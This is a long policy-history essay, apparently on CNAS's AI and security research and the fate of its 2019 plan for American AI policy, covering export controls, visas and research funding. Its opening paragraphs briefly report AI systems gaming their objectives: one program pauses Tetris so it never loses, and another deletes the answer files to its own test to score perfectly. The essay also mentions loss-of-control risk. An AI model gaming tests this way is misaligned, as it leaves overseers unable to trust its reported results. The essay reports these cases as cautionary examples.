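CNAS's research agenda had mentioned "control problems" without defining them. Horowitz and colleagues took the idea from AI safety research, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others. They wrote that AI systems can learn in unexpected ways that conflict with their designers' intentions. They concluded from this only that machine learning was not mature enough to run nuclear operations without human control. Most of their paper concerns older automation that follows written rules.

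Scharre had used similar research in *Killer Apps*. One program learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so that it would never lose. Another deleted the files containing the answers to its own test and received a perfect score. Yet he also assured readers that there was "no need to fear a robot uprising" and that the real threat would come from humans. This was fair to say of the narrow systems of 2019, but nobody had wanted the program to delete those files, and he did not ask what might happen if a much more capable system behaved the same way.

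CNAS researcher Jacob Stokes has since taken up that question in the center's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He considers a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, exists or is imminent. He lists five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China, including "large-scale misalignment or loss of control".

Stokes wants Washington to put AGI on the agenda of its talks with Beijing. He also wants it to rehearse how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. The reasoning in *Killer Apps* implies that China would have reason to hurry if it learned of such preparations. Stokes accepts that rivalry and coordination will conflict, and thinks policymakers must live with that.

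Other researchers dispute whether hurrying is dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that Horowitz co-edited, Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states are likely to misjudge each other. Faster development could make the world more stable by shortening that period. This could be true even if Scharre was right about the danger of badly tested systems, which faster development might worsen.

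### Offence, defence and the commissioned papers

Much of this work contributed to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Stability Project*, a two-year effort supported by a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. CNAS commissioned short papers from outside specialists on topics including military procurement, nuclear communications, attacks that fool AI systems, and Russia's state-led AI programme. One was about when researchers should withhold their work, as OpenAI did for much of 2019 with the full version of its language model GPT-2.

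A paper published in War on the Rocks on 19 December 2019 examined whether AI would help attackers more than defenders. If drone swarms and tools for finding software flaws favour attackers, states will find it easier to use force and will be more afraid of being attacked, so arms races and wars become more likely. AI could have a calming effect if these technologies favour defenders instead. The possibility that they favour attackers is a reason to worry about competition even if every system works as intended, a reason *Killer Apps* had not given.

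The war in Ukraine has produced evidence for both sides of the argument. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that drones seem to have helped freeze the front lines, because neither army can gather troops for an assault without the other seeing them. At sea, Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. Most drones in Ukraine still have human pilots, so this is at best indirect evidence about AI.

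### Do armed forces cut testing to keep up?

Two years after *Killer Apps*, Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) gave two military examples of how a slow bureaucracy can still rush important steps. The first was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American service members. Nineteen of them died in a crash caused by a dangerous airflow condition, after the programme had carried out only 33 of the 103 tests planned for that condition. The second was the F-35 fighter, which went into production before its first test flight, although the whole programme took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment.

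These cases show that the Pentagon cuts testing, but not that it does so because of foreign rivals. The V-22's programme manager blamed a funding deadline, and no other country was about to field a competing aircraft. Scharre also cited a 2019 RAND study that found the Pentagon's testing methods "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI was safe, which is a reason to expect accidents with or without a race.

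Other pressures discourage states from rushing to field AI. Commanders want weapons that work, and in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre described American officers as sceptical of AI and armed forces as generally slow to change. CSET noted that bureaucracy and the difficulty of testing might delay military AI. The claim that fear of a rival makes states field unsafe AI is still plausible, particularly in wartime, but Scharre has not documented a case.

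### Is "arms race" the right term?

*Killer Apps* is subtitled "The Real Dangers of an AI Arms Race", but Scharre wrote in July 2019 that the situation did not resemble earlier arms races. He explained why in his 2021 article, using the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two or more comparable rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. Military spending normally grows about 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race growth exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 25. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of its budget.

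That shows AI was not driving American military spending. It doesn't show how fast spending on AI itself was growing, which would matter in a race over a single kind of weapon, such as battleships before 1914. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours in October 2025, gives his more recent figure as roughly 1 per cent. If the two estimates count the same things, AI spending has grown faster than the budget as a whole, though from a small base. Both estimates leave out spending by private companies, which pay for most AI development.

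Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", which means that steps that make one state safer make others less safe. He still speaks of an "arms race in speed", a phrase he borrows from biologists, who use it for predators and prey that evolve in response to each other. Other CNAS authors are less careful to avoid the arms race comparison. In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Bill Drexel wrote that the contest between China and the United States echoed both the nuclear arms race and the space race.

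Scharre has the stronger argument about military budgets. His warning is still just as serious, because it was about governments that believe they are in a race.

### Safeguards that states have adopted

The clearest progress has been on nuclear weapons. The United States has made human control over their use official policy, and Britain and France have made similar statements. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the principle in November 2024. Russia has not joined them, and Scharre would like all five long-established nuclear powers to make a joint statement.

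The principle is broad enough that a person who approves whatever the screen recommends is formally in control. In CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), Stokes and three co-authors still asked Washington to work out exactly how and when to keep humans in the loop. In their view, the risk of any particular use depends on the role of humans, how far an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attackers or defenders.

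The Pentagon issued ethical principles for AI in 2020, and in May 2021 it ordered a new framework for testing and monitoring AI systems. In 2023 the State Department launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The declaration is not legally binding, and more than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

The main rivals have only started to talk. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Militaries have no equivalent of the circuit breaker that stock exchanges use to halt trading, and Scharre said in 2025 that he did not know how to put a speed limit on war.

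He also offers no way to verify a promise about automation. Governments can count a rival's missile silos by satellite, but checking this kind of promise would require inspecting the software and procedures inside a country's nuclear forces, and no government will let a rival do that.

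## The December 2019 plan for American AI policy and what became of it

On 17 December 2019 CNAS published *The American AI Century*, in which Rasser, Lamberth and Riikonen explained how the United States could keep its lead in AI. Most of the paper consists of 25 recommendations on research, talent, technology theft, hardware, norms for the use of AI, the government's own readiness, and technical standards.

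*The American AI Century* described the United States as living off investments made decades earlier. Federal spending on research and development of all kinds had fallen from about 1.2 per cent of GDP in 1976 to about 0.7 per cent in 2018. The American share of the world's research spending had fallen from 69 per cent in 1960 to 28 per cent in 2016. But one would expect that share to fall as other countries grow richer, and the figures closest to AI looked much better for the United States. Five American technology companies spent $80.5 billion on research and development in 2018, while Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent together spent $9.1 billion.

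A week later, Rasser argued in *The United States Needs a Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Policy, 2019) that leadership in AI would bring a country more power than leadership in any other emerging technology. He called for a national strategy involving the whole of society. But at the launch event in January 2020, according to CNAS's transcript, Lynne Parker, the White House's deputy chief technology officer, told Rasser that the country "clearly" had a strategy and now needed to carry it out.

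### $25 billion a year for research

Rasser, Lamberth and Riikonen wanted the federal government to spend $25 billion a year on AI research by fiscal 2025. Knight (2019) opened Wired's coverage, *Washington Must Bet Big on AI or Lose Its Global Clout*, with this figure, the largest in the plan. They started from about $4 billion for unclassified defence research in fiscal 2020, a Bloomberg estimate, and nearly $1 billion that the White House had requested for civilian research. Spending would have to grow by about 38 per cent a year to rise from $5 billion to $25 billion in five years.

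They called this "a modest sum in relative terms", because it was less than 19 per cent of the president's request for all unclassified research in 2020. It looks larger beside their historical comparisons, which put the cost of the entire Manhattan Project at $23 billion in 2018 dollars and that of the Apollo programme at an average of about $22 billion a year. They wanted most of the money to go to risky basic research that companies have little reason to fund, such as new AI methods and new kinds of chip.

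The starting figure was uncertain. Parker said that until a few months earlier nobody had added up what each agency spent on AI, and the new total left out defence. Peterson (2021), in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*, put defence AI research at about $1.5 billion, well under half the Bloomberg estimate. If that was also the level in 2020, the plan called for a tenfold rise, or about 58 per cent a year.

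Congress set much lower funding goals in the National AI Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021. They started at a little over $1 billion a year across three civilian agencies and rose modestly over five years. Two months later the NSCAI asked for far more than CNAS's researchers had. Peterson reports that it wanted funding for civilian AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and funding for defence AI research to reach $8 billion by 2025.

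*AI Startups Raised $242 Billion in One Quarter* (Griffin, 2026) puts civilian spending at about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. That is more than three times the 2020 figure, though some of the rise may reflect changes in what agencies count. The tables from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, include projects whose main emphasis is not AI, and they did not include the new national AI research institutes until the 2022 report. Rasser and his co-authors had warned that agencies short of money might relabel existing work as AI.

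The official series still leaves out defence, so nobody can say exactly how far the total fell short. For the total to reach $25 billion, defence would have had to supply almost $22 billion.

In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion in fiscal 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, an office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. That request alone would exceed the target. The office had received $225.9 million the year before. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that only $1 billion of the request was in the base budget. The Pentagon also asked for $4.2 billion for its own AI computing infrastructure, all of which depended on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget bills, according to the military news site Defence Blog. Even if Congress agreed to everything, most of the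 money would go to developing and fielding military systems, whereas the 2019 plan had put basic science first.

Private investors have meanwhile spent on a scale that the plan did not account for. By Griffin's count, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo together raised $188 billion in the first three months of 2026. This makes the federal target look less necessary for building leading AI systems, but it does little for university researchers, who were the plan's main concern.

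Rasser, Lamberth and Riikonen proposed cheaper access to computing for researchers. They estimated that the computing for DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero would have cost about $35 million at cloud prices, far more than a university could afford. They wanted Congress to expand two National Science Foundation (NSF) programmes that gave researchers access to commercial cloud services, and to offer tax breaks to companies that donated computing time.

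The 2021 law instead set up a task force to design a shared national facility, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). In 2023 the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). The NSF launched a pilot the next year, and its *NAIRR at 2 years* describes researchers, teachers and students across the country using it. This one came closest to being carried out of the plan's ideas about research.

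### Visas

More than half of the top AI researchers in the United States were foreign nationals, and many who came to work in technology depended on the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers. Congress had capped it at 85,000 a year since 2005, including 20,000 for people with graduate degrees. Employers filed 236,000 applications in 2017. The government's refusal rate for new applicants rose from 6 per cent in fiscal 2015 to 32 per cent in fiscal 2019.

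Rasser, Lamberth and Riikonen wanted Congress to raise the cap, remove it altogether for people with advanced degrees, and reserve a share of visas for small companies, which struggle with the cost and paperwork. They also proposed a new route, the "F-prime" visa, in three phases:

1. A student wins a place on an approved graduate programme related to AI, passes vetting by the FBI and the State Department, and promises to work in an AI-related field in the United States for at least ten years.
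2. On graduating, the student receives a conditional ten-year green card and may work for any American employer.
3. After nine years of work, the holder may apply for permanent residence or citizenship, which the government grants once the ten years are complete.

An H-1B worker needs an employer as sponsor, which favours large companies and makes it hard to change jobs. The second phase of F-prime would cleverly avoid this by tying the worker to the country and the field instead of an employer. But ten years is a long time in AI, and the proposal doesn't cover what would happen to somebody who left the field in year six.

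The plan's argument that there is a labour shortage is weaker than its case for attracting exceptional researchers. The plan concedes that the shortage of AI specialists is hard to quantify, so it uses estimates for cybersecurity and for science and engineering jobs in general. One of these estimates comes from a study co-produced by a manufacturers' association, whose members would benefit from a larger supply of workers.

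Congress adopted none of this. Neufeld (2025), in *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy*, found that the law on temporary work visas had barely changed since 2000 and that employers were registering for more than three times as many H-1Bs as were available. Rasser and his co-authors also wanted AI specialists added to Schedule A, the Department of Labor's list of occupations so short of workers that employers can skip a step in sponsoring a green card. This would not have needed a new law, but IFP's *High-Skilled Immigration* notes that the department has not updated the list since the 1990s and that it covers only nurses and physical therapists.

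The executive branch has since made the H-1B harder to get. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on many new petitions, which Google can afford more easily than a start-up can. His administration then replaced the random lottery with one that favours higher-paid workers, which may help some AI specialists because their salaries tend to be high.

### Chips and the machines that make them

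China needed foreign semiconductor manufacturing equipment to make more of its own chips, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held 90 per cent of the world market for it. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, made the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the newest chips. Rasser, Lamberth and Riikonen therefore proposed that the United States agree with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Singapore on broad restrictions on selling this equipment to China. They wrote that controls on chips themselves should be "rare and targeted", like those on Huawei.

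The two halves of this proposal complement each other. A country that can buy chips but can't make them remains dependent on its suppliers, and the suppliers keep earning money. Refusing to sell it chips while still selling it the machines to make them gives it both a reason and the means to produce its own.

Rasser and his co-authors conceded one serious risk, that losing sales to China could leave American toolmakers with less money for research. The toolmakers paid for research out of their profits, and Chinese factories accounted for much of the recent growth in equipment sales. They wanted federal research money to make up some of the loss, along with subsidies for refitting existing American factories, which they preferred to building new ones because a new advanced factory could cost $20 billion.

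Since October 2022 the United States has controlled both the machines and the most powerful AI chips, so it adopted the first half of the proposal and rejected the second. It also acted before its allies. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains why that was risky. China by itself would probably have needed decades to replace the American equipment, but with Dutch or Japanese help it might have needed only a year or two. Dutch and Japanese companies had avoided competing with American ones in some kinds of equipment because it was unprofitable, and the controls could have changed that. The three governments reached a deal in early 2023.

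The chip controls had a gap from the start, which let Nvidia sell China slightly slower chips that the Commerce Department judged nearly as good for training AI. Allen (2025) describes how the government tightened the rules in October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025. Trump partly reversed this in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the earlier rules had allowed, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Chinese companies can also use advanced chips remotely without importing them, and the Commerce Department has issued a rule on such access.

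The equipment controls are narrower than the plan intended. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that the rules for China as a whole stopped only the most advanced machines, while toolmakers kept selling China "vast quantities" of other highly capable equipment. Some Chinese companies under tighter restrictions evaded them by disguising their identities. The committee also complained that allied rules did not match American ones, and SpaceWar reports that this let foreign companies sell machines that American companies could not. Ball (2025) told Congress that the controls had "large gaps".

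These sales make it hard to judge the risk to research budgets. Toolmakers have kept a large Chinese business, so the broad ban that Rasser, Lamberth and Riikonen proposed has never been fully tested. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* adds that China began its drive to replace foreign equipment long before the controls, which means some of those sales were at risk anyway.

In a 2026 article in AI Policy Bulletin, CNAS researchers still argued that controlling chipmaking machines matters more than controlling any specific chip, and they asked the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling to Chinese customers or servicing their machines.

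Congress went further on subsidies than the plan did. It authorised a programme for chip factories in January 2021 but at first gave it no money. The NSCAI asked for about $35 billion, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for factories. Much of this went to the enormous new plants that Rasser and his co-authors had thought too expensive, including some with foreign owners, such as TSMC's in Arizona, which now makes advanced chips.

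### Norms and standards

The plan divides the dangers of AI into misuse, accidents and "structural" risks. Structural risks include the danger, raised in *Killer Apps*, that competitors will take shortcuts on safety. Rasser, Lamberth and Riikonen wanted the government to work with safety researchers and to adopt principles for its own use of AI, starting with an advisory board's draft of the principles that the Pentagon issued in 2020.

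Some American companies and universities had helped China monitor the Uighurs, occasionally without knowing it. The plan called on Congress to extend an existing law restricting exports of police equipment to China so that it also covered hardware that identifies people by face, voice or gait. It also suggested barring Americans from investing in companies such as SenseTime. The Treasury imposed such a ban on SenseTime in December 2021.

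They proposed a White House subcommittee on standards for measuring and testing AI, which would also write an official definition of AI. Their best example of why tests matter was GLUE, a set of language tests from New York University. AI systems reached top scores on it, and the university had to build a harder version. They suggested that the government review its testing methods "at least every five years", which was slow even then, since GLUE had needed replacing after only about a year.

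The National AI Initiative Act defined artificial intelligence and gave much of the standards work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with a funding goal of $93 million by fiscal 2025. NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023 and now houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that no federal body yet has the scale and technical depth the job needs.

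### Who influenced whom

Several of the plan's proposals became policy in some form, but that is weak evidence that the plan was the cause. Moore and Work had chaired the AI Task Force together, and both also sat on the NSCAI. The commission's interim report, published six weeks before the plan, had similar priorities, so either group could have influenced the other. Work said in January 2020 that the commission had deliberately held back most of its recommendations, while CNAS's team had concentrated on making recommendations.

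The two sets of proposals also differ in ways that suggest they were developed independently. The NSCAI's *The Talent Competition* (2021) recommends green cards for foreign students with job offers who earn science and engineering doctorates at American universities. Rasser and his co-authors had designed F-prime not to require a job offer. The NSCAI also wanted to double the number of employment-based green cards so that fewer people would need an H-1B, whereas CNAS's researchers wanted more H-1Bs. The NSCAI's *Technology Protection* calls for "targeted" equipment controls and a presumption against licensing two advanced kinds of lithography machine, which is narrower than the plan's broad restrictions.

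The American government was already concerned about chip equipment when the plan was published. Ball credits Trump with identifying the issue in 2019, and by then American officials were pressing the Dutch not to let ASML ship its most advanced machine to China. The plan may have helped make a broader policy respectable.

A second CNAS report from the same month may have had a more direct route into government. Congress had ordered an independent assessment of American strategy in Asia, and *Rising to the China Challenge* (Ratner, Kliman and colleagues, 2019) made nearly a hundred recommendations on subjects from missiles to diplomacy. Rasser and Scharre were among the co-authors. The technology chapter repeats the proposal on chip equipment, and a separate chapter on talent repeats the one on H-1B visas. The technology chapter also recommends returning federal research spending of all kinds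 to 1.2 per cent of GDP. It differs slightly from the first report on equipment, recommending that the United States impose its own restrictions while it negotiated with allies, which is closer to what happened in 2022. Ratner and three co-authors, Rush Doshi, Peter Harrell and Daleep Singh, later joined the Biden administration. People who held these views therefore reached office, though they may have held them before they wrote the report.

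### A contest with China

Work said at the launch event that he and his colleagues were "unabashed" about wanting America to win the AI race, because the winner would set the rules for how the world uses AI. Scharre had spent that year warning about such language, and in *Killer Apps* he had asked for talks with China and Russia. None of the plan's 25 recommendations is for talks with Beijing, although Ratner and colleagues did recommend such talks.

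Rasser asked Work how far the two countries should separate their AI research. Work thought entanglement had gone too far, citing the theft of intellectual property and the roughly 500 Chinese military scientists who had studied in the United States. But he said the NSCAI was still in "a heated debate". Some members thought separation was pointless because most AI research was public, and business leaders had warned that breaking the ties would be enormously expensive. The commission eventually settled on "targeted disentanglement", as NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* calls it, and a regular high-level dialogue with China.

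Riikonen herself raised another objection, that efforts to stop Chinese espionage were already hurting Asian Americans, including scientists wrongly accused of spying. In response, she proposed screening visa applicants for specific signs of risk before they arrived and teaching universities which technologies and methods to watch. That is better than suspecting people because of their ancestry. But her example of a warning sign was funding from China's government, which also pays for ordinary students to go abroad, so the screening could still flag many people who had done nothing wrong.

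In May 2020 Trump suspended visas for certain Chinese students and researchers with ties to military-civil fusion. The NSCAI later proposed a special review process for applicants with ties to foreign military and intelligence research.

In the last question, Frank Hoffman of the National Defense University asked whether the White House realised that the revolution it was promoting could put large numbers of Americans out of work. Parker replied that people had always adapted to new technology, and that more than 350 companies had pledged over 14 million training opportunities. Rasser called this "a good, positive note to end on". The plan proposes training Americans to build and use AI, but has no proposals for supporting people who lose their jobs to it.
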